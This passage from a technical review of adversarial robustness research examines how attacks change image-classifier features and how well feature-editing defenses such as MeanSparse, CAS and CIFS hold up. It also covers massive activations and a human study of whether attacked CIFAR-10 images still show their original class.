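Carletti and colleagues also grouped active channels whose grids had a cosine similarity above 0.95, meaning that they showed almost the same pattern across the image. More robust networks had more channels in such groups, and the effect was strongest in the larger networks.

Carletti and colleagues did not compare attacked images with natural ones, so their results are not evidence about what attacks do to features. The results do, however, affect how to interpret such comparisons. If a channel is active on every natural image, only an unusual value in that channel would suggest an effect of the attack. Channels that nearly duplicate each other also make it hard to interpret counts of affected channels, since an attack that changes one will probably change its near-duplicates too.

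### Channels that count against the correct class

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, asked which channels an attack activates, and whether those channels help or hurt the correct class. They define the relevance of a channel as the rate at which a class's logit changes when the channel's value changes:

$$g_j = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial h_j}$$

For the features just before the output, a feature's relevance is its weight $w_{y,j}$. Raising a feature raises the network's score for "airplane" if its weight for that class is positive and lowers the score if the weight is negative. In earlier layers, the relevance depends on all the later layers, and Yan and colleagues estimate it with a small additional classifier.

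They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, and attacked both with 20 steps of PGD. For each class, they averaged every feature over all the test images, separately for the natural and attacked versions. They divided the averages by the largest one, then sorted the 512 channels from the most positive weight to the most negative.

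In the ordinary network, natural images mainly activated channels with positive weights, while attacked images amplified those with negative weights. Adversarial training brought the two patterns much closer together by raising the activations of positively weighted channels on attacked images and lowering those of negatively weighted ones. But about 150 of the channels ranked between 350th and 512th still had much higher average activations on attacked images than on natural ones.

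Small increases in many channels can together lower the correct logit considerably without making any single feature look unusual. Yan and colleagues report only a few values. For airplane images, the channels ranked 300th to 512th had averages above 0.1, on a scale where the largest average is 1, and were active on more than 40% of images. This activity seems widespread and moderate, but the values could still be extreme, because 0.1 could be far outside the normal range of a channel that stays near zero on almost every natural airplane image.

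Finding the channels that cause the error would also require comparing their weights for the correct class with their weights for the class the network chose. A negative weight for the correct class is not enough. If a channel has a weight of −0.1 for both "frog" and "deer," raising it lowers both logits equally and does not help change the prediction from frog to deer.

The choice of reference group matters here too. Yan and colleagues compared attacked airplane images with natural ones. If the attack makes the network classify the image as a bird, the channels with negative weights for "airplane" may be the ones that natural birds activate, so their values would be high for an airplane but normal for a bird. Bai and colleagues' count of active channels has the same limitation, because it also compares images within one class.

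### Successful and failed attacks

Both studies average over all attacked images, whether or not the attack fooled the network, which makes it hard to compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Yan and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 classified none of the attacked images correctly, so its averages cover only misclassified images. The adversarially trained network classified 46.6% of the attacked images correctly, so the attack failed on nearly half the images in its averages. It gets another 15% or so wrong even without an attack, which leaves about 38% where the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one.

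Averaging over successful and failed attacks could by itself make the gap between natural and attacked images look smaller. Suppose an attack raises some feature by 1.0 when it succeeds and by 0.2 when it fails. The average increase would be 1.0 in the ordinary network and about 0.63 in the adversarially trained one, even though successful attacks raise the feature equally in both. Some of the improvement that Bai and colleagues and Yan and colleagues attribute to adversarial training may therefore come from the larger number of failed attacks. I don't expect this to explain all of it, since the features must have changed in some way for more attacks to fail.

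The adversarially trained network also correctly classified 69.0% of attacked automobiles but only 16.7% of attacked cats, so the automobile averages mostly reflect failed attacks and the cat averages mostly reflect errors. Yan and colleagues found that the most active channels for automobiles were usually those with the largest weights for "automobile," while the most active channels for cats ranked between 26th and 125th by weight. This comparison is the closest either study comes to separating failed attacks from successful ones, but cats and automobiles differ in too many other ways for it to isolate the effect of the attack.

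The correct class had the highest or second-highest logit for 71.7% of the images attacked with PGD, so it ranked second in nearly half of the errors. Many successful attacks therefore seem to leave much of the evidence for the correct class in place. This is only weak evidence that the feature changes were moderate, because a ranking doesn't show how far the correct class's logit was below the highest one.

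### Features of the wrong class

An attack can succeed by weakening the features of the correct class, by strengthening those of another class, or by doing both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the two effects in ordinary ImageNet networks. They divided each attacked image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. If the correct class's logit rose by $d_0$ and the target class's logit fell by $d_t$, they computed

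$$r = \log_2 \frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

for that square. A value above 1 means that the perturbation in the square did at least twice as much to promote the wrong class as to suppress the right one, and a value below −1 means the reverse. Different parts of the same perturbation often had different roles. The suppressing parts tended to lie on the regions the network used to recognize the original object, and the promoting parts on regions it associated with the target.

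Xu and colleagues then looked at individual channels of a 152-layer ResNet under PGD attacks. For each channel, they marked the image regions where its value was in the top 5% for the whole dataset. When an attack changed the predicted class from airliner to seashore, the marked regions for airplane-related channels in the last block shrank and those for beach-related channels grew. The same happened with lamp and sofa channels when an attack changed the prediction from table lamp to couch.

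In these examples, the attack seems to have imitated the features of the target class. A value in the top 5% is high, but natural images often produce such values, so the result doesn't show that the attack went beyond the natural range. Xu and colleagues illustrated the effect with only a few images and did not study adversarially trained networks.

### High on average or outside the natural range?

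Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether attacks turn one natural kind of feature vector into another or create kinds that natural images never produce. They took feature vectors from a ResNet-50 after each of its four main blocks, where each vector held the values of all channels at a single grid position. They sampled 100 vectors from each of 1,000 images and mapped them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. The results were consistent with those from two other mapping methods and across both datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

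In the ordinary network, natural and attacked vectors already differed after the first block, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that attacks create new kinds of features instead of imitating natural ones. After adversarial training, the attacked vectors had much the same distribution as the natural ones.

This is the best evidence here that attacks on adversarially trained networks keep feature values within the natural range, but it comes from looking at t-SNE maps, which do not preserve distances. A small, consistent shift in many features could separate two groups of vectors even if every value were ordinary. Two groups could also overlap on the map even if a few attacked vectors had extreme values in one or two channels. The separation in the ordinary network is also hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' examples, unless attacks strengthen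 some features of the target class while disturbing many others.

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports a similar result for the layer before the output. Late in ordinary training, the feature vectors of each class gather tightly around their mean and the class means spread out evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. Gradient-based attacks destroy this pattern in ordinary networks, but it survives in adversarially trained networks, with looser clusters. With TRADES, the pattern was much weaker, even though the network fitted its training data equally well. Neural collapse is usually a property of training images, which a network may classify correctly even under attack, so the surviving clusters may mostly reflect failed attacks.

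The same paper reports that choosing the nearest class mean in the early layers of an ordinary network still classifies many attacked images correctly. This fits Siddiqui and Breuel's maps if the attack causes a small early shift that later layers amplify.

An older study of an ordinary network did find extreme values, but not by every measure. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) compared 4,000 attacked images with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the first fully connected layer of a VGG network. Many attacked images had extremely large values by one measure. But along the directions in which the features vary most, they lay mostly near the center, while natural images covered a larger area. Attacked images also had unusually low logits. On average, a natural image had one class with a logit above 20, while an attacked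 image had 0.01.

### Averages of maximum values

Averaging a channel over its grid can hide a local extreme. Suppose every position in a channel's 4 by 4 grid has a value of 0.5, and an attack raises one of them to 4.5. That value is now nine times as high, but the channel's average has only risen from 0.5 to 0.75. The output layer receives only the average, so the local jump affects the prediction just as raising every position by 0.25 would. In earlier layers, though, the position of a large value can matter.

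*Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) comes closer to measuring such extremes. For each image, it takes the largest value in each channel's grid, then averages these maximums over all images of a class. The measurements are for CIFAR-10 airplanes in the last block of several adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, one unmodified and the others with added modules that rescale feature values. The 2023 journal version adds that attacks change only some of the values within a channel's grid, which is a reason to look at maximums as well as averages.

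The features of natural and attacked images differed most in the network whose module rescales every grid position separately. At first this network seemed much more robust than the unmodified one, with 64.8% accuracy under PGD compared with 44.3%. But its accuracy fell to 46.7% when the attack concentrated on the module, so it was about as robust as the unmodified network despite the larger difference. Bai and colleagues had suggested that a network is more robust when attacked and natural images activate its channels at similar rates. This result casts some doubt on using the size of the difference as a guide to robustness.

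The maximum values are still averages over images. If one attacked airplane in a hundred had a feature value ten times the normal maximum, the class average would rise by only 9%.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not filled this gap. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between an image's features and the class means at each layer of an ordinary ResNet-20. A threshold on this similarity detected 80.28% of attacked images. But cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a feature vector. Doubling every feature would leave it unchanged, so it can't show whether the values are extreme.

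*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) plots the whole distribution of feature values after the fourth block of a ResNet-18. In a network trained with an added rescaling module, the distribution had two peaks, and the left one appeared only for attacked images. The paper's hypothesis is that this peak comes from the adversarial perturbations. The peak is at relatively low values, so even the values specific to attacked images are not unusually large. However, the plot combines many channels, and a value that is ordinary for the whole layer can be extreme for one channel.

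*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) measures how strongly attackers can manipulate features, meaning patterns in the data. In networks trained on "robust" versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of house-number images), attackers could manipulate features about as much as in ordinary networks, and the features were less robust than in adversarially trained networks. This supports the view that adversarial training limits how far an attack can move features, but the paper does not compare feature values with their natural range.

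A fairly simple direct test would be to find, for each feature of an adversarially trained network, the value that only 0.1% of natural images exceed, then count how many features exceed their limits on each attacked image. With 512 features, natural images would have an average of about 0.5 features over the limit, so attacked images would need clearly higher counts. The test would have to separate successful attacks from failed ones and from images the network already misclassified. It should also compare each attacked image with natural images from its original class and with those from its predicted class.

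None of these studies reports such a count. The adversarially trained networks for which they report both feature measurements and robust accuracy are also much weaker than the top RobustBench models, whose errors may look different in feature space.

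## What happens when feature values are clipped, suppressed or flattened?

Researchers change unusual feature values and attack the network again to test whether those values cause its errors or only accompany them, which measurements alone can't show. They have flattened small variations, capped large values and suppressed channels that count against the correct class. Flattening and suppression seemed to make adversarially trained networks harder to fool, but most of the gains disappeared under better attacks or fairer comparisons. In networks trained without adversarial examples, removing the very largest values made predictions easier to change.

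What an experiment that edits features can show depends on whether the attack comes before or after the edit. If a researcher edits the features of an image that has already been attacked and the prediction returns to the correct class, the edited values were part of the cause of the error. If the researcher instead builds the edit into the network and lets the attacker start over, the experiment tests whether the attacker needs those values, because the attacker may find another way to cause an error. Most published experiments let the attacker start over.

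### Flattening small variations

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, removed the smallest deviations and left the large ones alone. Their method modifies a finished, adversarially trained network without retraining it:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each channel $j$.
2. Choose a number $\alpha$, which sets how wide a band around the mean to flatten.
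3. Whenever the network processes an image, compare each value $a$ in the channel with the channel's mean.
4. If the two differ by no more than $\alpha\sigma_j$, replace the value with the mean. Otherwise, leave it as it is.

In symbols,

$$\tilde{a} = \begin{cases} \mu_j & \text{if } |a - \mu_j| \le \alpha\sigma_j \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the network is unchanged, and with a very large $\alpha$ every image would produce the same features. Amini and colleagues argue that moderate values of $\alpha$ hardly affect clean accuracy but strongly weaken adversarial perturbations.

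Under AutoAttack, the operator raised accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. If these gains were real, they would mean that some successful attacks depend on many feature changes, each too small to stand out in any single channel.

Flattening erases small changes near a channel's mean, but there is reason to doubt that it helps much, because it can also enlarge changes that cross the edge of the flattened band. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, so every value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5. An attack that moves a value from 0.47 to 0.53 now has no effect, but an attack that moves a value from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.56, which is three times as large a change as without flattening.

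If the channel's values are Gaussian, these two effects nearly cancel. About a fifth of the values lie inside the band, but averaged over all starting values, a tiny push changes the output 99.6% as much as it would without the operator. An attacker who pushes thousands of values slightly in the right direction should therefore lose little of the combined effect. Real channels are often far from Gaussian, and the operator would weaken small pushes more in a channel whose values cluster tightly around the mean.

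### Misleading gradients

The operator does, however, interfere with how attacks search. Its output is constant inside the band, so the slope there is zero, and the jump at the edge of the band doesn't appear in the slope either. Backpropagation therefore gives a gradient attack no information about how to change these values, even where a slightly larger change would affect the prediction, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

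Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their operator masks gradients. To check whether the masking explained the gains, they tried gradient-free attacks and an adaptive attack (one designed for this defense), and concluded that the improvement was real. But the tailored attack on RobustBench, which uses a smooth substitute for the operator to restore the missing gradient signal, erased the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

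The ImageNet figure also looks uncertain because Amini and colleagues report lower accuracy for the same modified network under 50 steps of plain PGD (61.78%) than under AutoAttack (62.12%), which is normally the stronger attack. This could be due to an error in the table or different test images, but it could also mean that AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples.

AutoAttack can miss far more than that. To expose this weakness, Boytsov and colleagues (2025) built randomized ensembles of classifiers, each with an extra component in front of it. One ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack, so even AutoAttack's gradient-free component, Square Attack, is not a reliable safeguard.

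A defense can also fail after its designers have attacked it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. Most of the thirteen added no robustness, since their accuracy fell to that of a baseline model. The same happened to MeanSparse, though its original gain was much smaller.

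*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) describes a related method that sets some feature values to zero in an already trained network. To test for gradient masking, the paper runs AutoAttack, tries adversarial images made against the original network, and measures certified robustness with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image. The images made against the original network are a useful check because they contain perturbations found with working gradients. But randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for the averaged classifier, not the one under attack. None of the three tests is an attack designed around the zeroing step, so the same doubt applies as with MeanSparse.

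MeanSparse gave almost no benefit in ordinarily trained networks, possibly because attacks on these networks change features by more than the width of the band, while attacks on adversarially trained networks make smaller changes that the operator can remove. This explanation is consistent with evidence that adversarial training limits how far attacks move features, but Amini and colleagues' result does not establish that the explanation is correct.

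### Capping large values

The opposite approach is to leave small deviations alone and limit large ones. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposes a bounded version of ReLU. Ordinary ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the bounded version also replaces values above a cap $t$ with $t$. The argument is that a small perturbation can grow from layer to layer when nothing limits the values, whereas a capped feature cannot move by more than $t$. With a very high cap, the function behaves like ordinary ReLU.

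Capping feature values limits how much an attack can change the logits, but it also limits the correct class's lead, so a cap alone doesn't protect the prediction. In the earlier example, 640 features have weights for "frog" and "deer" that differ by 0.1 each. If every feature lies between 0 and $t$, an attack can change the gap between the two logits by at most $640 \times 0.1 \times t = 64t$. The features of a natural frog image are also capped at $t$, so the frog logit can lead by at most $64t$ before the attack (ignoring the constants $b_k$). Halving the cap halves both limits, so capping can only help if attacks rely on large feature values more than natural images do.

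Backdoor attacks seem to meet that condition. In a backdoor attack, someone adds doctored images to the training data so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, limited the damage by giving each channel its own cap after training. They chose the caps using a small set of clean images, aiming to keep the logits on those images nearly the same as the original network's and to prevent any input from producing a very large lead for one class.

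On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, these caps reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 99.4% to 2.2% and clean accuracy from 91.6% to 88.4%. So large values can cause errors that capping can prevent. The caps worked much less reliably against a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, which still succeeded 26% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. The same trigger succeeded 82% of the time against an earlier clipping method.

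The chessboard pattern is the backdoor most like an ordinary adversarial perturbation, because both make faint changes across the whole image. Clipping might therefore work less well against adversarial perturbations than against patches, but Wang, Miller and Kesidis did not test ordinary adversarial examples.

### Suppressing channels

In adversarially trained networks, attacks activate channels that natural images of the class rarely use, and two defenses target this pattern. Bai and colleagues' channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) attaches a small extra classifier to a late layer and uses that classifier's weights to strengthen some channels and weaken others. The network trains with this module in place, so later layers can adapt to it.

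Yan and colleagues objected that nothing in CAS ensures that it suppresses the harmful channels. Their own defense, CIFS, estimates how each channel affects the leading classes:

1. A small classifier, called a probe, makes a preliminary prediction from the layer's features.
2. CIFS adds up the probe's two highest logits and computes how the sum would change if each channel's value rose slightly.
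3. It converts the result for each channel into a multiplier. Channels that would lower the sum get multipliers close to zero.
4. It multiplies the channels by these numbers and passes them to the next layer.

Using the probe's top two classes helps because when its first choice is wrong, its second is often correct. When Yan and colleagues used only the top class, any attack that fooled the probe also fooled the whole network, because CIFS then strengthened the channels of the wrong class. When they used the top two, the probes classified 48.7% of images correctly under an attack aimed at them, while the full network classified 55.0% correctly.

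A version of the suppression that only switches off negatively weighted channels reduced the average activity of most of those channels on airplane images from above 0.1 to below 0.05, on a scale where the largest channel is 1. It raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 46.6% to 49.9%. A version that also strengthened the most relevant channels reached 51.2%, and accuracy on attacked cats, the weakest class, rose from 16.7% to 22.3%.

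Later tests in the same paper make these gains less impressive. The table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The PGD attacks use 100 steps, and the CIFS figures are for the version that also strengthens relevant channels.

| Test | Unmodified | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the final output only | 44.7% | 88.2% | 49.9% |
| PGD, most damaging choice of target | 44.7% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
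| Two attacks from AutoAttack, 2,000 images | 44.0% | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| PGD, each network at its best point in training | 49.5% | 45.7% | 49.8% |

CAS's high accuracy in the first row overstates its robustness. Accuracy under this attack was higher than the 86.7% CAS reached on clean images, a clear sign that the attack was following misleading gradients. When Yan and colleagues instead attacked the extra classifier inside the first CAS module, accuracy fell to 43.2%, below that of the unmodified network.

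CIFS holds up better against attacks on its own modules, and it keeps a gain of about two percentage points under the reduced AutoAttack. The last row suggests that most of its benefit comes from reducing overfitting. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit late in training, when they keep improving on the training images while their robust accuracy on test images declines. The unmodified ResNet-18 peaked around the 75th of 120 rounds of training and then got worse, a decline that CIFS mostly prevented. If training stops at the best point for each network, CIFS adds only 0.3 percentage points.

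In a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, CIFS was worse at the best point, with 52.0% compared with 54.2%. CIFS also reduced accuracy under PGD from 48.8% to 43.7% when Yan and colleagues trained with TRADES instead of standard adversarial training.

Activity in the harmful channels is unlikely to be a main cause of the remaining errors, since CIFS greatly reduced that activity but the best robust accuracy hardly changed. It could still play a weaker causal role. An attack might work through the harmful channels in the unmodified network and through others when CIFS suppresses them.

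### Attacks aimed at features

The attack that exposed CAS used a classifier already built into the network. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, extended the idea to networks without one. They freeze the network, train a small classifier on the features of each intermediate block, and choose a block to attack together with the final output. With $z_{out}$ for the network's logits and $z_{mid}$ for those of the small classifier, the attack uses the mixture

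$$z = \beta\,\frac{z_{out}}{s_{out}} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{z_{mid}}{s_{mid}}$$

where each $s$ is the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class. Dividing by the lead puts the two sets of logits on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets how much the final output counts. Once the intermediate features have fooled the small classifier, the attack concentrates on the output alone.

LAFEAT found more errors than AutoAttack in every CIFAR-10 defense that Yu and colleagues tested. The table compares a few of these defenses. The first column of results gives the figures their designers originally reported, usually under a weaker attack.

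| Defense | Originally reported | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 58.0% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Prototype conformity loss | 32.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Standard adversarial training and TRADES lost only 0.1 points more than they had under AutoAttack, so their intermediate features don't seem to contain a large weakness that attacks on the output miss. The defenses that try to shape features fared much worse. Feature scattering trains on images chosen to move the features as far as possible from their natural values, and the prototype conformity loss restricts where the features of each class may lie. AutoAttack alone had already exposed most of the weakness in both defenses. Yu and colleagues did not test CAS or CIFS.

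To test whether more robust intermediate features help, Yu and colleagues adversarially trained two WideResNet-32-10 networks and added classifiers at the intermediate blocks of one, so that its features there also had to withstand attacks. Under an untargeted version of LAFEAT, accuracy was 41.05% without the added classifiers and 41.26% with them. A difference of 0.2 points between two networks could easily be chance, though Yu and colleagues present it as evidence that robust intermediate features help. Accuracy on clean images differed more, at 79.6% without the added classifiers and 83.5% with them.

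### Large values that protect

Some very large values appear to help, although all these defenses assume that unusual activity is harmful. Massive activations are a handful of values, typically fewer than ten, that are orders of magnitude larger than the others in the same layer. Researchers first described them in language models. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, also found them in image classifiers trained without adversarial examples, including a ResNet-18 where the largest were around 15,000.

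As training continued, these values grew at about the same time as the networks became harder to fool. To test whether the values contributed to this robustness, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest ones to zero and attacked the networks again. They measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack. The results below are for a small vision transformer.

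| Change to the network | Clean accuracy | Consistency under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% |
| Four largest activations set to zero | 59.38% | 21.88% |
| Four random activations set to zero | 71.72% | 38.75% |

Two small language models showed the same pattern when the attacker altered the numerical representations of their input text. In one, consistency fell from 59.4% to 2.0%.

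Fahradyan and colleagues' explanation concerns the points where neurons switch on and off. A ReLU neuron is off when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. As long as no neuron switches, the network behaves like a single linear function. The inputs at which a neuron switches form a boundary, and the distance from a layer's input $x$ to that boundary is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

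where $w$ and $b$ are the neuron's weights and constant. A massive activation can make this distance large. Suppose it has a value of 100 and the neuron gives it a weight of 0.5, while all the other inputs together contribute between −3 and 3. The sum is then between 47 and 53, and a small perturbation can't bring it below zero. Without the massive activation, the sum could be close to zero and a slight change could switch the neuron.

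In many networks, residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so a massive activation that appears early can persist and have this effect in every later layer, moving boundaries away from the data. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation keeps every boundary at least a chosen distance away, provided that it dominates the other values and that no neuron gives it too small a weight. The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks with residual connections, but not the attention and normalization layers of a transformer. In the vision transformer, setting the four largest values to zero raised the count of boundaries near each image from 47.6 to 62.0, while setting four random values to zero changed it only to 47.2.

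Distance from these boundaries does not guarantee robustness. A purely linear classifier has no such boundaries, yet Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum argument shows how easily small changes to many inputs can fool it. The prediction also depends on how steeply the logits change between boundaries, and the proof does not limit that steepness.

The zeroing experiment is fairly good evidence that large values can protect the network, because zeroing the same number of random values had almost no effect. But zeroing the large values also reduced clean accuracy by 12.5 points, so some of the lost consistency may come from general damage to the network. The attack budget in the vision transformer evaluations was only 0.0025, less than a tenth of the usual 8/255.

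Massive activations are large but not rare on natural images. Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier work on language models, which found that these values were nearly the same for every input. Setting them to zero badly damaged the models, but setting them to their average made almost no difference. A single cap for a whole layer could remove such values and the protection that comes with them. A separate cap for each channel, set just above that channel's normal range, would leave them in place and still block values that only an attack produces.

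## Do some attacks really change what the image shows?

Some attacks on adversarially trained models change what people see in an image. In a small human study of attacked images that the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model misclassifies, about 28% no longer clearly showed their original class. If an attacked frog now looks like a deer, a model that classifies it as a deer is arguably right, but robust accuracy counts this as an error because the label is still "frog." Counting these invalid images makes robust models look worse than they are. But people can still recognize most of the images the model gets wrong, and removing the invalid ones hardly changes the gap between the model and people.

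*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that fools the classifier but that an ideal observer would still assign unambiguously to its original class. Robustness benchmarks can't consult such an observer for every image, so they assume that no change within the budget alters the true class. This assumption is usually safe for ordinary networks, which attackers can fool with changes that nobody sees, but it is less safe for adversarially trained ones.

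### Why the changes become visible

An attack can fool an ordinary network without changing what the image shows. In one of Augustin and colleagues' examples, a targeted attack quickly makes an ordinary classifier very confident in the wrong class, but the only visible change is fine-grained noise. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its answer when such noise appears. To get the answer "deer", an attacker then has to change something the network still relies on, which is often something people rely on too, such as the shape of the head. Augustin and colleagues note that attacks on models trained with an $\ell_2$ budget tend to produce features of the predicted class once the attacker's own budget is large enough. They conclude that such images are no longer adversarial in the strict sense, because the true class has changed or become ambiguous.

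*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation. A flexible network can learn many ways to separate two classes, and adversarial training removes many of those that make it sensitive to meaningless changes. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the patterns that remain should be the ones people use, since a pattern could survive every small perturbation and still mean nothing to a person.

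Even attacks on ordinary networks contain some recognizable content. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) attacked 270 ImageNet networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each image per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each image. A perturbation from a single network looks like noise, but the average showed the outline of the object. People who saw only the averaged perturbation, rescaled to make it visible, picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. Averaged perturbations lowered the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from one network lowered it only to 63.3%.

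In these untargeted attacks, the outline was usually the original object with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the image reduces the object's contrast. This weakens the evidence for the original class without adding features of another. The result therefore doesn't show that attacks on ordinary networks produce invalid images. Targeted attacks more often added features of the target class.

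### Visual counterfactual explanations

Researchers use these visible changes to explain what a classifier has learned. A visual counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to look for the model to name another class. For an image $x$, a target class $t$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, Augustin and colleagues define it as

$$x^{(t)} = \underset{\|x-z\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max} \; p_t(z)$$

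where $p_t(z)$ is the probability the model gives to class $t$ and $z$ must be a valid image. This is the same search as a targeted attack. The result is useful as an explanation only if the model becomes confident when recognizable features of class $t$ appear, and not before.

Adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee this, because adversarially trained models are often confident about images that belong to none of their classes. Augustin and colleagues' method, RATIO, adds a second term to the training objective:

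$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{in}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon_i} L(y, f(z))\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{out}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon_o} L(u, f(z))\right]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second trains the model to output $u$, an equal probability for every class, on unrelated photographs that have been attacked to raise its confidence. On CIFAR-10, a standard adversarially trained model gave its top class an average probability of 55.8% on unrelated images, and one of the RATIO models gave 33.9%. The two were about equally robust at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 (70.4% and 70.5%), and the RATIO model was more accurate on clean images (93.5% compared with 90.8%).

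Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, get visible changes from ordinary classifiers without retraining them. Their method runs the attack through a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into realistic images by removing the noise in steps:

1. Add some noise to the image and let the diffusion model remove it. This also removes most of the fine-grained noise that an attack would add.
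2. Give the cleaned image to the classifier and compute how to change the original pixels so that the target class becomes more likely. Make a small change and repeat, for 50 steps.
3. Find the regions that changed most, and restore the rest of the picture from the original.

This changed the classifier's answer on photographs of faces at least 95% of the time. When the goal was to add or remove a smile, a separate face-recognition network still matched 99.9% of the altered faces to the original person. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, take a similar approach but attack the compressed code from which a generative model reconstructs the image. Their method turns a handwritten 4 into a 9 by curling and extending the 4's left prong.

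In RATIO, the classifier's own gradients produce the visible features. In the other two methods, the generative model keeps the image realistic, so a convincing smile doesn't show that the classifier ignores meaningless noise. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a model can have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones. Their method, which trains the model on counterfactuals, made the counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible by their measure and improved robustness.

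### A human study of the failures

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked how often attacks on CIFAR-10 images change what the images show. The WideResNet-94-16 they trained leads the RobustBench list, and AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images at the usual budget of 8/255.

Three members of the research team classified all 2,629 attacked images, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the original versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images. The human judges were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. Every human judge did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, and the average drop was 25%.

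Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. Under this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. They call 39% of the invalid images deceptive because most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. For example, an attacked image of a horse could look clearly like a dog. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

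To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify the 7,371 attacked images that the model got right. This gives 90.46%, close to the limit that their scaling laws predict for models. The table shows how the results change without the invalid images.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
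| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

### How much do invalid images explain?

Invalid images account for 7.27 points of the model's 26.29% failure rate, or a little over a quarter of it. The other 19.02 points are errors on images that still show their original class by the judges' rule. Removing the invalid images raises the model's score by almost six points and the human score by about the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't shrink. Invalid images are a good reason not to expect 100% on this benchmark, but they don't explain why the model does worse than people.

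The attack may not have caused all of these errors, since the model already misclassifies 632 of the unaltered images. The attack caused 1,270 errors on valid images if none of the 632 were among the invalid images, and 1,902 if all of them were. So the attack fooled the model but left the object recognizable in between about 13% and 19% of test images.

The figure of 727 is uncertain. All three judges belonged to the research team and knew the dataset well. The rule also makes it easy for an image to count as valid, since two lucky guesses are enough. But some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. The judges' scores imply that they misidentified more than a tenth of the original versions, and the rule ignores those answers.

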